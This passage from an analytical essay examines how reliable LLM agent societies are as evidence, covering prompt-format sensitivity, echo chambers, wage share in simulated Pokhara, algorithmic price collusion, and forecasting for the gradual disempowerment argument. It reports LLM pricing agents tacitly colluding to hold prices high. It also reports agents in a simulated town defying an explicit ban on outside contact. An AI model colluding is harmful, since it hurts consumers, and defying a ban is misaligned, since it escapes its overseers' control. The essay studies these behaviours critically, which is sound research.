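The October paper also compares agents playing fixed programs with agents playing each other, which bears more directly on societies. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed programs, switching from prose to bullets changed its cooperation by an average of 27.1 points. Against another GPT-5.2 agent, the change was 75.2 points. This would be expected if each agent responds to the other's moves, so that one defection leads to another. Interaction between agents also increased the effect of formatting for Claude and Gemini, by 46.2 and 28.7 points, but reduced it for DeepSeek by 8.8 points. Testing one agent alone therefore doesn't show how much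 a formatting choice will matter in a group, or even whether it will matter more or less there.

### An echo chamber that changed between May and October

The team's other simulation has 100 agents debate on a social network whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each agent has a fixed opinion on a five-point scale. Over 15 rounds, active agents see their neighbours' recent posts and can post, repost, reply or do nothing. The researchers then check whether agents interact mainly with their own side. Their measures include the share of interactions that stay within one side and stance assortativity, which is 0 if agents mix at random and 1 if they interact only with their own side.

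In the May paper, GPT-5.2 agents formed clearer echo chambers when the starting network connected more like-minded agents to each other. Assortativity rose from 0.142 on the least sorted network to 0.247 and 0.287 on the others, and the share of same-side interactions rose from 46% to about 54%. Who knows whom should affect an echo chamber, so this isn't a flaw in the simulation, but a claim about echo chambers has to state the kind of network it covers.

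Putting different agents in the best-connected positions changed the strength of the pattern, but same-side interactions stayed between 69% and 76% in every version. This is puzzling because a network with about the same degree of sorting produced only 54% in the previous test. The paper doesn't seem to explain the difference.

In May, Ye and colleagues also changed three settings that a designer might pick without much thought. Doubling the number of posts an agent sees, from five to ten, raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. Neither making agents active more often nor letting them remember more rounds had a significant effect. For GPT-5.2, their October paper reported that activity had a clear effect on assortativity (a difference of 0.068), while the number of posts had almost none (0.001). The October analysis compared runs with the same random seed, which makes small differences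 easier to detect, but this can't explain why the effect of the number of posts disappeared. Ye and colleagues had warned in May that a null result doesn't prove robustness, and the October result for activity supports that warning.

The October paper also examines the steps inside the simulation. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 agents the same persona as prose or as bullets and compared matching decisions. The two versions chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but picked the same person to reply to or repost only 55.1% of the time. Agents with prose personas interacted with the other side 5.15 percentage points more often, and assortativity ended 0.194 lower.

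So the format seems to have changed whom agents talked to, which then changed the network, but Ye and colleagues say they haven't established that causal path. A researcher could test it by making the agents in both versions talk to the same partners. If the networks then no longer differed, the choice of partner would explain the original difference.

### The TRAILS audit

Ye and colleagues organised the choices that a researcher should vary into a checklist they call TRAILS, the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations. Its first part covers changes to the simulated system at three levels:

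- **Agent:** the model, the agents' traits and goals, how they form and revise beliefs, and how their memory works.
- **Interaction:** who meets whom and when, what they can do, and how any intervention reaches them.
- **System:** the network or institutions around the agents, and the size and make-up of the population.

The other part covers changes to how the researcher presents the same system to the model, such as the layout, the wording, the order of instructions and the format in which an agent sees past events.

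They argue that a claim should be no stronger than the audit behind it. A study that only suggests a hypothesis needs just enough checks to show that the result isn't an artefact of one prompt, seed or model. A claim about mechanism needs checks at all three levels, and a claim about policy needs the most. Open-ended simulations and high stakes also call for more checking. Before seeing the results, the researcher should state the claim, choose the variations and decide which results would preserve the claim. The claim is then classed as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

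By this standard, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents settle into stable cooperation is sensitive to implementation. Nearly all the results from the simulated towns would count as hypotheses, because the researchers varied few of these implementation choices.

One objection is that every method is sensitive to something. Ye and colleagues agree, but note that other fields have procedures for handling this, such as rerunning a statistical analysis under every reasonable choice. A more practical objection is the number of runs an audit could require. TRAILS has 13 dimensions, including the model. If a researcher gave the other 12 just two options each and tried every combination on four models with 30 runs each, the audit would need 491,520 runs. Changing one dimension at a time would need only 1,560, but would miss choices that matter only in combination. Ye and colleagues advise researchers to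 start with the dimensions closest to the claimed mechanism.

The rule also needs adjusting when the agents represent AI systems. TRAILS is for simulations of human behaviour, where a person's decision should not depend on whether the prompt uses bullet points. But a real company's purchasing agent will have a prompt, and if the prompt's format changes its behaviour, that is a fact about such agents. An audit would then show how widely the behaviour varies among the prompts that companies might write. If the behaviour appears with only one of those prompts, the audit would still rule out a claim about "LLM agents" in general.

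### Why wages stayed flat in Pokhara

As tourism grew in simulated Pokhara, the wage share fell from 0.90 to 0.20. This looks very much like the first step of disempowerment, in which an economy grows while workers' share of it shrinks. It is a hard case because the researchers changed one factor, repeated the runs and traced where the money went, which is much of what a claim about mechanism requires.

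Their figures show that the result has a simple arithmetic cause. If all tourist spending counts as business revenue, subtracting it leaves what the residents spent. That was about 202,000 rupees at the lowest arrival rate and 203,000 at the highest, so residents' spending was practically constant. Wages were constant too, at about 260,000. The wage share is then roughly:

wage share = 260,000 / (202,000 + tourist spending)

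With tourist spending of 87,639, 370,576 and 1,133,633 rupees, this gives shares of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.19, almost exactly what Regmi and colleagues measured. So the falling share shows only that wages didn't move, and the claim about the mechanism has to explain why they didn't.

Regmi and colleagues write that gains concentrate at owners, which suggests that owners chose to keep money they could have shared. But agents hardly ever used the pricing tool, and menu prices were sticky from the start. If an owner never considered a price, that price is little evidence of what the owner wants. The owner might also have considered the price and judged it to be right, and we can't tell which happened from the number of calls to the tool.

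Two other possible causes are workers who couldn't talk to each other and businesses without owners. A third is that sales don't seem to have required staff. At the highest arrival rate, 458 businesses traded in a town of 100 agents, who also had to eat and move around. In a real café, more customers mean more work, and an owner who can't find waiters has to offer better pay. If tourists could buy from an unstaffed business, there would have been no pressure to raise wages, however generous or greedy the owners were.

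A simulated town where businesses sell without workers is a bit like an economy after automation, so the result is more relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than it first appears. It is also less informative, because the designers would have built the conclusion into the simulation. The simulation would also skip the step at issue, in which employers stop needing people.

Further runs could distinguish between these explanations. The table shows what each change to the runs would suggest. Regmi and colleagues accept that runs with the reminder in the first row could refute their claim.

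| Change to the town | If wages then rise with revenue | If wages stay flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remind owners that they can raise pay | Owners had overlooked the option | Owners don't want to raise pay, or the cause lies elsewhere |
| Give every business an owner | Missing owners held wages down | Owners with a choice leave pay alone |
| Limit sales by the number of staff on shift | Businesses hadn't needed workers | Owners don't compete for workers even when short of them |
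| Remove the cap on conversations | Workers hadn't been able to bargain | Talking makes no difference, or agents don't talk about pay |

Researchers could also start some menus at half the usual price. If owners left even those prices alone, they would seem not to be paying attention to prices. If owners corrected them, leaving the other menus unchanged would look more like a decision.

Regmi and colleagues have released every transaction and tool call, so anyone can compare businesses that have an owner with those that don't, and no new runs are needed. The data might also show why businesses held 5.1 million rupees more at the highest arrival rate than at the lowest, when revenue was only about 1 million higher.

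The audit should also include a second model. Regmi and colleagues ran the low and high arrival rates only with Qwen. Their runs with gpt-oss-20b used the normal rate and the temporary shock, so we don't know whether wages would stay flat across the same range with that model. If wages stayed flat with several models, with owners in every business and with sales that depend on staff, the mechanism claim that LLM owners don't pass on gains would be well supported.

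### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Research on pricing software shows how a simulated mechanism can be compared with market data. The question was whether programs that set prices for competing firms might learn to keep prices high without being told to.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this with Q-learning, an older form of AI that involves no language. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates, one for each price it could charge in each situation. After each round it updates the entry it used:

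new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. At first the program often tries prices at random, and later it mostly picks the price with the highest estimate.

In the simulated market, each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither of two firms could gain by changing its own price in a single round, is about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs setting the firms' prices saw only prices and their own profits and couldn't communicate. With two firms, the programs' profits ended, on average, about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

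High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the pricing programs might simply have failed to learn how to undercut each other. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price and watched the other. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to the old level. The threat of this punishment made cutting prices unprofitable. By intervening on the intermediate step, the researchers showed how the high prices lasted. They also found that the result held when the firms differed in cost or demand and under several kinds of uncertainty.

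Critics doubted that this could happen in real markets because the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn and rivals could exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also describes these two barriers.

### German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for the effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. German stations must report their price changes to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed prices for the whole country. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change prices more often or react faster to its rivals.

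Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example because their owners are more ambitious. The researchers therefore estimated the software's effect using adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters, which a single station doesn't control.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises the study's published finding that margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. In an early version of the study, the rise was 28% and began only about a year after both had adopted. Stations without local competitors didn't gain.

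This pattern is more informative than a simple rise in margins. If the software only predicted demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained, and so should a station with no competitors. The gain appeared only when both rivals adopted the software, which suggests that it weakened competition between them. The year's delay also fits programs that need time to learn.

But the researchers couldn't look inside the software, so they didn't know whether it resembled Q-learning, and they couldn't force a station to cut its price to see how its rival responded. Other mechanisms can also raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when one of them adopts faster pricing technology. The German result fits this less well, because a single adopter there made no difference. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to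 Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes another way prices can rise, in which firms estimate demand with a wrong model and then choose the best price according to that model. It also cites Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who found that high prices arise when one firm commits to a learning algorithm and the other roughly optimises against it. The German data are stronger evidence that pricing software can soften competition than they are for any particular account of how it does so.

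### LLM agents that set prices

Companies can use LLMs without a long training period, which removes the barriers that made critics doubt the first simulations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. They prompted each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say that its competitor was a computer.

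The researchers used two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermines profitability. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, the agents given the first prompt showed they also knew that undercutting sells more.

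To find out why, Fish and colleagues read the plans that agents wrote for themselves between rounds. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and most of these were about avoiding one. This is a correlation, and the written plan might not have affected the price. So the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set a price again.

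Across 3,024 such tests, prices rose by 0.039 on average. That is about 4% of the difference between the monopoly price and the unit cost (Fish and colleagues round it to 5%). Replacing the plan also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected the price by itself. But when the researchers used sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the sentence must have mattered. This method, which they call implantation, is a good model for testing claims about mechanisms in LLM agents because it tests the intermediate step directly, which no one can do with a human manager.

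The effect is small, though, and Fish and colleagues call fear of price wars only a contributing factor. Their evidence of actual retaliation is also weaker than the word "punishment" suggests. When the competitor's price was 1 lower in one round, an agent's price in the next round was on average 0.10 lower with the first prompt and 0.02 lower with the other. Because agents tend to stay near their own previous price, a permanent cut of 1 by the competitor would eventually lower the agent's price by about 0.20 under the first prompt.

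In the study's demand model, if a firm permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.60, its competitor would lower its price by only about 0.06, and the firm's profit would rise by about 14%. An average reaction of this size wouldn't deter a firm that understood the market. Agents may have reacted more strongly to large cuts than the average suggests, but it seems likely that caution did more than retaliation to keep prices up.

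Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with GPT-5.2, with noise in the market and with different algorithms at the two firms. They acknowledge that the environment is simple and that they studied only one time horizon. By contrast, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two copies of the same LLM colluded readily, but an LLM and a Q-learning program didn't settle on a stable price within 1,000 rounds. The LLM tried to signal cooperation through its prices, but the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the signals. The two papers may have tested different mixtures, so a claim about "different algorithms" needs to name the algorithms.

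Another open question is how the number of firms affects collusion. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, most research on algorithmic collusion concerns markets with two firms, but both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more firms. There might therefore be much less collusion in a town with 40 cafés.

No one has yet compared the behavior of LLM agents with market data. Fish and colleagues mention that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing, so a study like the German one may become possible.

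### What made the comparison possible

The German study could test a mechanism from a simulation because petrol is a narrow market. Stations sell nearly the same product and compete with others nearby, and their prices were on record. The researchers could also estimate when each station adopted the software. Stations adopted it at different times, so there was always a comparison group.

It also helped that the simulated mechanism had an observable consequence. Programs can punish each other only if both firms use them, so margins should rise only after both firms adopt. Researchers can check this without knowing anything about the software's internal tables.

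The Pokhara result has no such counterpart yet, but it could have one. If owners who leave decisions to AI agents don't pass gains on to their staff, cafés that hand their pay decisions to such an agent should raise wages less in a good season than similar cafés nearby. Researchers could check this by comparing payroll records and asking each café when it switched, though this would test only one mechanism in one trade.

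The larger claims in the disempowerment argument are harder to test this way. The labour share is measured for a whole country, AI reaches different firms in different forms over many years, and neighbouring countries adopt it at about the same time. If people's influence then declined, there would be no obvious comparison group whose economy had not changed.

### Whether the disempowerment argument specifies its mechanisms

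In a paper of August 2026, Jedlička asks the prior question of whether the argument describes its mechanisms well enough for anyone to test them. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He defines a social mechanism as a recurring causal process through which people, institutions and shared meanings affect how a technology spreads and what it does.

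He thinks both scenarios leave out several of these. People respond to what they believe about a technology as much as to what it does. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and workers could organise, or give up, because of forecasts about AI rather than its actual effects. Some people also mobilise against changes, and others mobilise against those people. Countries with different political systems may adopt AI at different speeds. Early choices can lock a society into a particular path. Some people may become attached to AI systems, while others react against pressure to use them. He calls the possible result a "social singularity", a break in social life that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause on its own.

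This criticism is partly right about testing. A scenario in which every response is too weak to matter is hard to refute with a simulation, because any resistance that appears could count as too weak. But Kulveit and colleagues are fairly specific about some steps. For example, they claim that a government becomes less responsive when it no longer needs its citizens' taxes. This claim includes a cause, an outcome and the step between them, which is enough to design a test. The claim about firms that spend automation profits on lobbying is nearly as specific.

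What both sides leave out is how strong these effects are, and the dispute depends on it. Suppose that each point of influence that firms gain over policy brings r further points through lobbying, but also provokes resistance that takes away s points. As long as r − s lies between −1 and 1, an initial gain of one point grows to:

total gain = 1 / (1 − r + s)

With an invented value of r = 0.8 and no resistance, one point becomes five. With resistance of s = 0.5, also invented, it becomes about 1.4. If r − s reaches 1, the gain has no limit in this model. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and Jedlička's objection could therefore both be right about the direction of every effect and still imply very different results.

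His own list is no easier to test as it stands. Attachment to AI systems could speed up disempowerment while reactance slows it, and he doesn't say which effect is stronger or when. He uses historical comparisons mainly to illustrate recurring patterns and doesn't claim AI will follow any of them.

But some of his mechanisms could go into a simulation. Researchers could give half the towns a forecast that machines will soon do all the work, give the other half a neutral text, and automate both groups at the same rate. If the towns with the forecast organised earlier or stopped training for jobs, expectation alone would have changed what happened in the simulation. Emergence AI's forged circular about a shutdown was a simpler version of this test. If the agents stood in for people, the test would mostly measure how LLMs predict people react to forecasts about AI, and LLMs' training data contain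 a lot of fiction on that subject.

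## Claims about speed, size and the effect of policies

A trend claim is about the direction, speed or size of a change in the target, for example that people's share of income will fall by ten percentage points within twenty years. A policy claim is about the effect an intervention would have in the target, for example that a tax on AI firms would halve that fall. Knowing the mechanism isn't enough to establish either kind of claim. Even if researchers proved that employers keep all the gains from automation, people's share of income could fall by one point or by forty, over two years or sixty, depending on how much work firms automate each year and how much of people's income comes from wages at the start.

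To turn a mechanism into a numerical estimate, researchers need a measured starting state and rates in real-world time, such as the share of jobs that firms automate per year. They also need a record of forecasts checked against what happened, because a model built on good data can still be wrong.

For disempowerment, even the starting state can be only partly measured. National accounts cover the human share of income fairly well, but no statistic covers political influence. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is a co-author of the disempowerment argument. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025, he said that another co-author, the chief executive of the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud considers the index very hard to build, because its designers have to define what it means for a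 group to want something and then compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

### Slow change in short runs

Many quantities move quickly towards a resting value at first and then more slowly. A simple formula for this is:

x(t) = x_end + (x_0 − x_end) × exp(−t / τ)

Here x_0 is the starting value, x_end is the value at which x settles, and t is the elapsed time. The time constant τ (tau) is the time it takes for about 63% of the change to happen. A run of length t therefore shows a fraction 1 − exp(−t / τ) of the whole change.

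| Length of run | τ = 10 weeks | τ = 1 year | τ = 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 18% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 26 weeks | 93% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 63% |

Most simulated societies run for two weeks or less, but a country's laws, schools and mix of jobs usually take years to change. The right-hand column is therefore the relevant one for disempowerment, and a two-week run would show 0.4% of the change.

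Noise would hide a change that small. In simulated Pokhara, wages differed by 2.7% between the lowest and highest tourist rates, and Regmi and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from chance with eight or nine runs at each rate. Suppose automation would eventually halve wages, with a τ of ten years. After two weeks wages would have fallen by 0.19%, about a fourteenth of the undetected 2.7%. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting this fall would take at least 200 times as many runs, or more than 1,800 at each rate.

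The formula also assumes that x never changes direction, but real processes often do. In the 26-week run of Pokhara, inequality rose at first, then fell until about week ten and levelled off, so a two-week run would have shown the wrong direction. Regmi and colleagues describe this as relaxation over roughly ten weeks, but that seems to be how long the economy took to settle. If τ were ten weeks, only 63% of the change would have happened by then.

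Extrapolating from early data can get the speed of a change wrong even when it gets the direction right. If wealth ranks in Pokhara had kept drifting from their starting order at the pace of the first two weeks, their correlation with that order would have been about 0.62 after 26 weeks, but it was 0.75.

Duvenaud expects a similar reversal in the real economy. He thinks services will get cheaper and better at first, and life will probably look really good for the average person, perhaps for a long time. He expects the frightening phase later, once the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it. If he is right, an accurate simulation of the early years would show people doing well, and someone who extended that trend would conclude that the hypothesis was false.

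### Speeding up the clock

A researcher could try to compress decades into days by speeding up everything in the simulation. This works only if every process speeds up by the same factor. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends partly on a race between automation and the laws that might respond to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both follow the formula from 0% to 100%, with a τ of five years for automation and ten years for law. Automation is furthest ahead after about seven years, when it is 75% complete and law is 50% complete. If the simulation runs both processes 500 times faster, the largest gap is still 25 points, but it appears after about five days.

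Simulated towns speed up lawmaking far more than anything else. In Emergence AI's second round, the Gemini agents amended their constitution 78 minutes after a forged circular arrived. A country might need years for an amendment, partly because legislators have to persuade people who are busy with other things. If a simulated town automated its jobs over several days but could change its constitution in an hour, law would always keep up with automation. A town with no way to change its rules would produce the opposite error, because its law would always fall behind. How far law lags behind automation depends on the ratio of their speeds, which nobody has measured for real countries.

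### Ten years in coarse steps

In *Agentopia* (2026), 100 agents live through ten simulated years, much longer than any other run described here. The program can cover so much time partly because agents plan a week at a time, have one slot a day for an activity of their own, and may repeat the same planned activity on several weekdays (Luo, *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, 2026).

An agent therefore gets about 3,650 such slots in ten years. Agents in simulated Pokhara made about 14 decisions per simulated day, so they would reach 3,650 in less than nine months. The comparison is rough because Agentopia's agents also arrange to meet each other. Still, the ten years contain much less behaviour than a reader might expect. For example, a worker with one decision a day can't skip lunch to attend a union meeting and then change their mind in the evening.

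Luo's own version, which had five agents and ran on a single consumer graphics card, shows that the amount of activity in a simulated year depends on the length of the time step. In a ten-week comparison, dividing each day into four blocks instead of one gave 2.72 times as many activity records per agent. The share of solo activity descriptions that repeated an earlier one word for word fell from 58% to 10%. Luo ran each setup only once and doesn't claim that the agents behaved more diversely.

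Long runs can also stall for reasons unrelated to society. In Luo's early tests, the agents' weekly reflections became word-for-word repetitions after three to five weeks. The repetition disappeared in later short tests, after Luo began varying the questions. One of the three main runs stopped after 50 weeks because the text sent to the LLM had grown too long for it. A researcher who sees only that a simulated society has stopped changing can't tell whether it has reached x_end or its LLM is producing the same text every week.

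These problems are less serious for Agentopia, because its purpose doesn't require a simulated year to match a real one. Its researchers define a "life reward", a score meant to reflect human well-being, and use it to select simulated experience for training LLMs. The trained model did 15.6% better on role-playing benchmarks. According to *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026), the Agentopia researchers acknowledge that the simulation's numerical systems are hard to align with real societies, and that its social feedback comes from AI models, not people. Regmi and colleagues add that Agentopia doesn't measure economic aggregates, so its ten simulated years produce no wage share to compare with a real country's.

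### Whether the first week foretells the rest

The shortness of runs would be less of a problem if the beginning of a run predicted its end. Akkil and colleagues suggest that this may be so in Emergence World, where they report that the five towns' crime counts separated within the first week and that each town's outcome was "essentially fixed by then". They conclude that predicting long-run outcomes from early observation looks feasible, which would let the operator of a group of agents step in before harm occurs.

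All the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents in two of the five towns died within a week, so there was no later behaviour to predict there. In the mixed town, the Claude agent Kade committed no crimes until day 10, so at least some individual behaviour changed after the first week.

With only five towns, it is also easy to find an early sign that seems to predict the outcome. The study has eleven indicators, and reading each on seven days gives 77 possible predictors. A meaningless predictor has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking the five towns correctly. If the 77 were independent, the chance that at least one did so by luck would be 1 − (119/120)^77, or about 47%. The true figure is probably lower because they aren't independent, but a pattern noticed after the run still isn't a forecast.

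A proper test would fix the rule first and then apply it to new towns. The company's second round had eight towns and could have been used for this, though its experimenters staged two of their three attacks after the first week, on days 10 and 13. Watching a town early on can't reveal a later shock from outside. For disempowerment, such shocks could include a war, an election or the release of a much better model.

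### Agents that change during the forecast

Even a good forecast for today's agents would go out of date. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the lead among models changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. At that pace, it would change three or four times in a period as long as the longest Pokhara run, and about 70 times in ten years.

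When the leading model changes, many companies will stay with a cheaper or familiar one, at least for a while. But developers retire old models. Akkil and colleagues note that other researchers can repeat their experiment exactly only as long as developers keep the model versions it used available.

Swapping the model altered every outcome that Regmi and colleagues compared, so it is risky to treat ten simulated years with one model as evidence about a real decade. A more careful design would run the same town on several generations of models and check whether behaviour changes steadily with release date. Emergence AI's two rounds are a crude version of this, but two generations are too few to show a trend, and the towns did not all change in the same way. In the second round, the Grok town died out just as fast as before, while the OpenAI town lasted much longer. The agents in the all-Claude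 town, who had committed no crimes in the first round, defied an explicit ban on outside contact in the second.

### The Lucas critique

People also change in response to policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical models of the economy couldn't predict the effects of a new policy, because they were estimated on behaviour under the old one. People's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes their expectations. One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Its effect depends on whether firms expect it to last. If they think it will end next year, they buy sooner, and a model estimated when firms expected a permanent credit will predict too little buying this year and too much next year.

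Predictions about a tax on AI use would have the same problem. Suppose firms have been automating 4% of their jobs each year, and a government announces a tax that starts in two years. A model that treats that rate as fixed predicts that firms will automate 8% of jobs before the tax begins. But some firms might rush to automate 15% by then, and others might wait to see whether the government loses the next election.

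LLM agents have an advantage over fixed rules here, because they can read the announcement and change their choices in response. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* lists this kind of feedback, in which beliefs and the economy change each other, among the main differences between economic and physical systems.

However, an LLM learned how firms respond to taxes largely from text about past taxes, so its responses also reflect behaviour under old policies. This may be good enough for a tax that resembles earlier ones, but there is little comparable text about what firms do when they can replace nearly all their staff.

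The critique also applies when the agents represent AI systems. A company can rewrite its purchasing agent's prompt the day after a new tax takes effect. A simulation that keeps the same prompt before and after the tax would leave out the company's response.

### Two agent-based models that faced the data

Older agent-based models, with hand-written rules, have sometimes met the standard that these claims require. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Sebastian Poledna, Michael Miess, Cars Hommes and Katrin Rabitsch (2023) simulated the Austrian economy with millions of agents representing households, firms and other parts of the economy. For periods whose data they hadn't used to set up the model, its forecasts could compete with those of two standard kinds of model. One predicts each economic variable from recent values of all of them, and the other, common in central banks,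 derives the economy's path from the choices of households and firms that plan ahead. They also used the agent-based model to forecast how Austria's pandemic lockdowns would affect the economy over the following years.

They did this with households and firms that follow fairly simple rules, but the starting state comes from national accounts, census data, business registers and tables of how much each industry buys from every other. Each time step is a calendar quarter, and official statistics later show whether the forecast was right. None of the simulated towns has all of this, not even Pokhara, which has a real map and balanced accounts.

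Even when a model uses good data and produces a good result, its agents may not be the reason. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and colleagues (2002) built the Artificial Anasazi model, which covers Long House Valley in Arizona from about 800 to 1350. Its agents are households that grow maize, store it, and move or split up as harvests change. The researchers estimated each year's harvests from evidence such as tree rings and soils, and compared the number and location of households with the archaeological record. The simulated population rose and fell roughly as the real one had. But some simulated households remained after the real valley emptied around 1300, and the researchers concluded that the environment alone couldn't explain the final departure.

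Marco Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model for *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*. He found that its good fit to the record depended on two parameters that adjust how many people the valley's land could feed. When he left out the households' decisions and assumed that the population always equalled that number, the result matched the record nearly as well.

The same check would be useful for LLM societies. The wage share in Pokhara follows almost exactly from a formula with constant wages, so any model with constant wages would reproduce it, even if its agents chose at random. A forecast from a society of LLM agents is evidence that the agents add something only if it is more accurate than the forecast of a simple model without agents.

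*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* ranks economic simulations by maturity on six levels, from agents with fixed rules to simulations that their designers align with real observations. Its survey found few systems that stay aligned with data over time or have validated mechanisms. It cautions that a high level doesn't by itself guarantee consistent answers about what would happen under different conditions.

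### A past that is in the training data

Testing a simulation on history is a less reliable way to build a record of forecasts when its agents are LLMs, because they may already know what happened. Suppose a researcher sets up a simulated town as it was in 2007 to see whether it has a financial crisis. An LLM trained on text up to 2025 has learned from thousands of accounts of that crisis, so its simulated bankers might sell their mortgage bonds because the prompt resembles the start of those accounts. The Austrian model doesn't have this problem, because its rules contain no text about what happened next.

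Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that LLMs could recall exact values of important economic statistics from the period their training data cover, even when told to use only information available at an earlier date. Hiding company names didn't work well either, because the models could often identify a company from a few clues. A correct "forecast" of 2008 might therefore be recalled from the training data, and the researcher has no reliable way to tell.

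Duvenaud described a possible solution in the 2025 interview. He and others, including Alec Radford, who helped create the first GPT models, were trying to train LLMs only on text from before a cut-off date such as 1930, 1940 or 1950. Researchers could then measure the probability that the 1930 model assigns to real headlines from 1940. An LLM assigns a probability to any text, so they could score it on events in general without first choosing a statistic such as the employment rate, which may turn out to be the wrong one.

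An LLM wouldn't forecast well without special prompts and training, which Duvenaud calls scaffolding. The researchers would improve the scaffolding until models trained only on older data forecast well, then apply it to a model trained on data up to 2025 and ask it to predict headlines from 2035.

This is a promising way around the memory problem, but it has weaknesses. Much less text survives from before 1930, so the model would probably be weaker than current ones. Modern footnotes or wrongly dated documents could leak later knowledge into it. The researchers also know how the 1930s turned out, and if they try enough versions of the scaffolding, they may keep one that merely fits that decade. With cut-offs in 1930, 1940 and 1950 and forecasts ten years ahead, they have only three decades to test on, and machines did not replace most human labour in any of them.

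Researchers could also apply the idea to simulated societies by running a town on the 1930 model, starting from census records, and comparing it with what happened to real towns in the following decade. The comparison would give some evidence of how well the model stands in for people, but not of how modern AI agents behave.

Duvenaud seems to expect different things from simulations and historical models. He is glad that people are simulating little villages and economies, and thinks this may help show what makes political systems stable, but he calls these models "very ridiculously oversimplified". He turned to the historical models for predicting the future.

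### Taxes designed by an LLM

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to use a toy agent society for policy. In its simulation, 100 workers, all running on a small Llama model, choose how many hours to work. A worker's income is hours multiplied by a fixed skill level, drawn from a distribution fitted to American census data. A separate planner agent sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the program divides the revenue equally among the workers. After each "tax year" of 128 steps, the planner sees how well the workers did and can change the rates.

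The planner's goal is to maximize social welfare, calculated by dividing each worker's utility (a numerical score for how well off the worker is) by their income before tax and adding up the results. Poorer workers therefore count for more. With the seven American tax brackets, the planner's rates raised this measure by 93% compared with the actual federal rates. Rates based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's 2001 formula for the best income tax raised it by 114%.

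Karten and colleagues report results within 10–35% of the Saez optimum, which is respectable for a planner that only sees past results as text. They also claim in their abstract that the planner's taxes improve welfare relative to Saez solutions, but the Saez rates did better in both comparisons of tax schedules. The Saez rates weren't an independent benchmark either, because the researchers found them by starting from the planner's solution and adjusting it.

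They conclude that LLMs can serve as "tractable test beds for policy design long before real-world deployment". To judge this, it helps to look at the Saez formula for the tax rate on an extra dollar at income z:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

- G is the value that society places on extra income for people who earn more than z, compared with the average person.
- a describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises.
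- e is the percentage by which people's income grows when the part of an extra dollar that they keep grows by 1%.

G is a value judgment, and a can be measured from tax records. e depends on how people behave, and it has a large effect on the result. In the simulation, e comes largely from the researchers' choice of utility function, which rises with income and falls with hours worked raised to a power δ. If utility rises in proportion to income, a worker who maximises it has e = 1 / (δ − 1). The table shows the results for top earners if G is 0 and a is 1.5.

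| Power δ in the workers' utility | Response e | Best top rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.1 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 57% |

So a researcher who picks δ has nearly picked the best top rate. When the planner ends up near the Saez rates, this shows that it solved the problem it was given. This evidence about the planner and the software would be just as strong if δ were completely wrong for real people.

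Evidence about a real tax has to come from people. Economists estimate e from tax returns before and after reforms, and a 2012 review by Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz put the best estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. With the same G and a, that gives top rates between about 85% and 63%. A finance ministry would like to narrow that range, but a simulation with a utility function written in advance can't do so.

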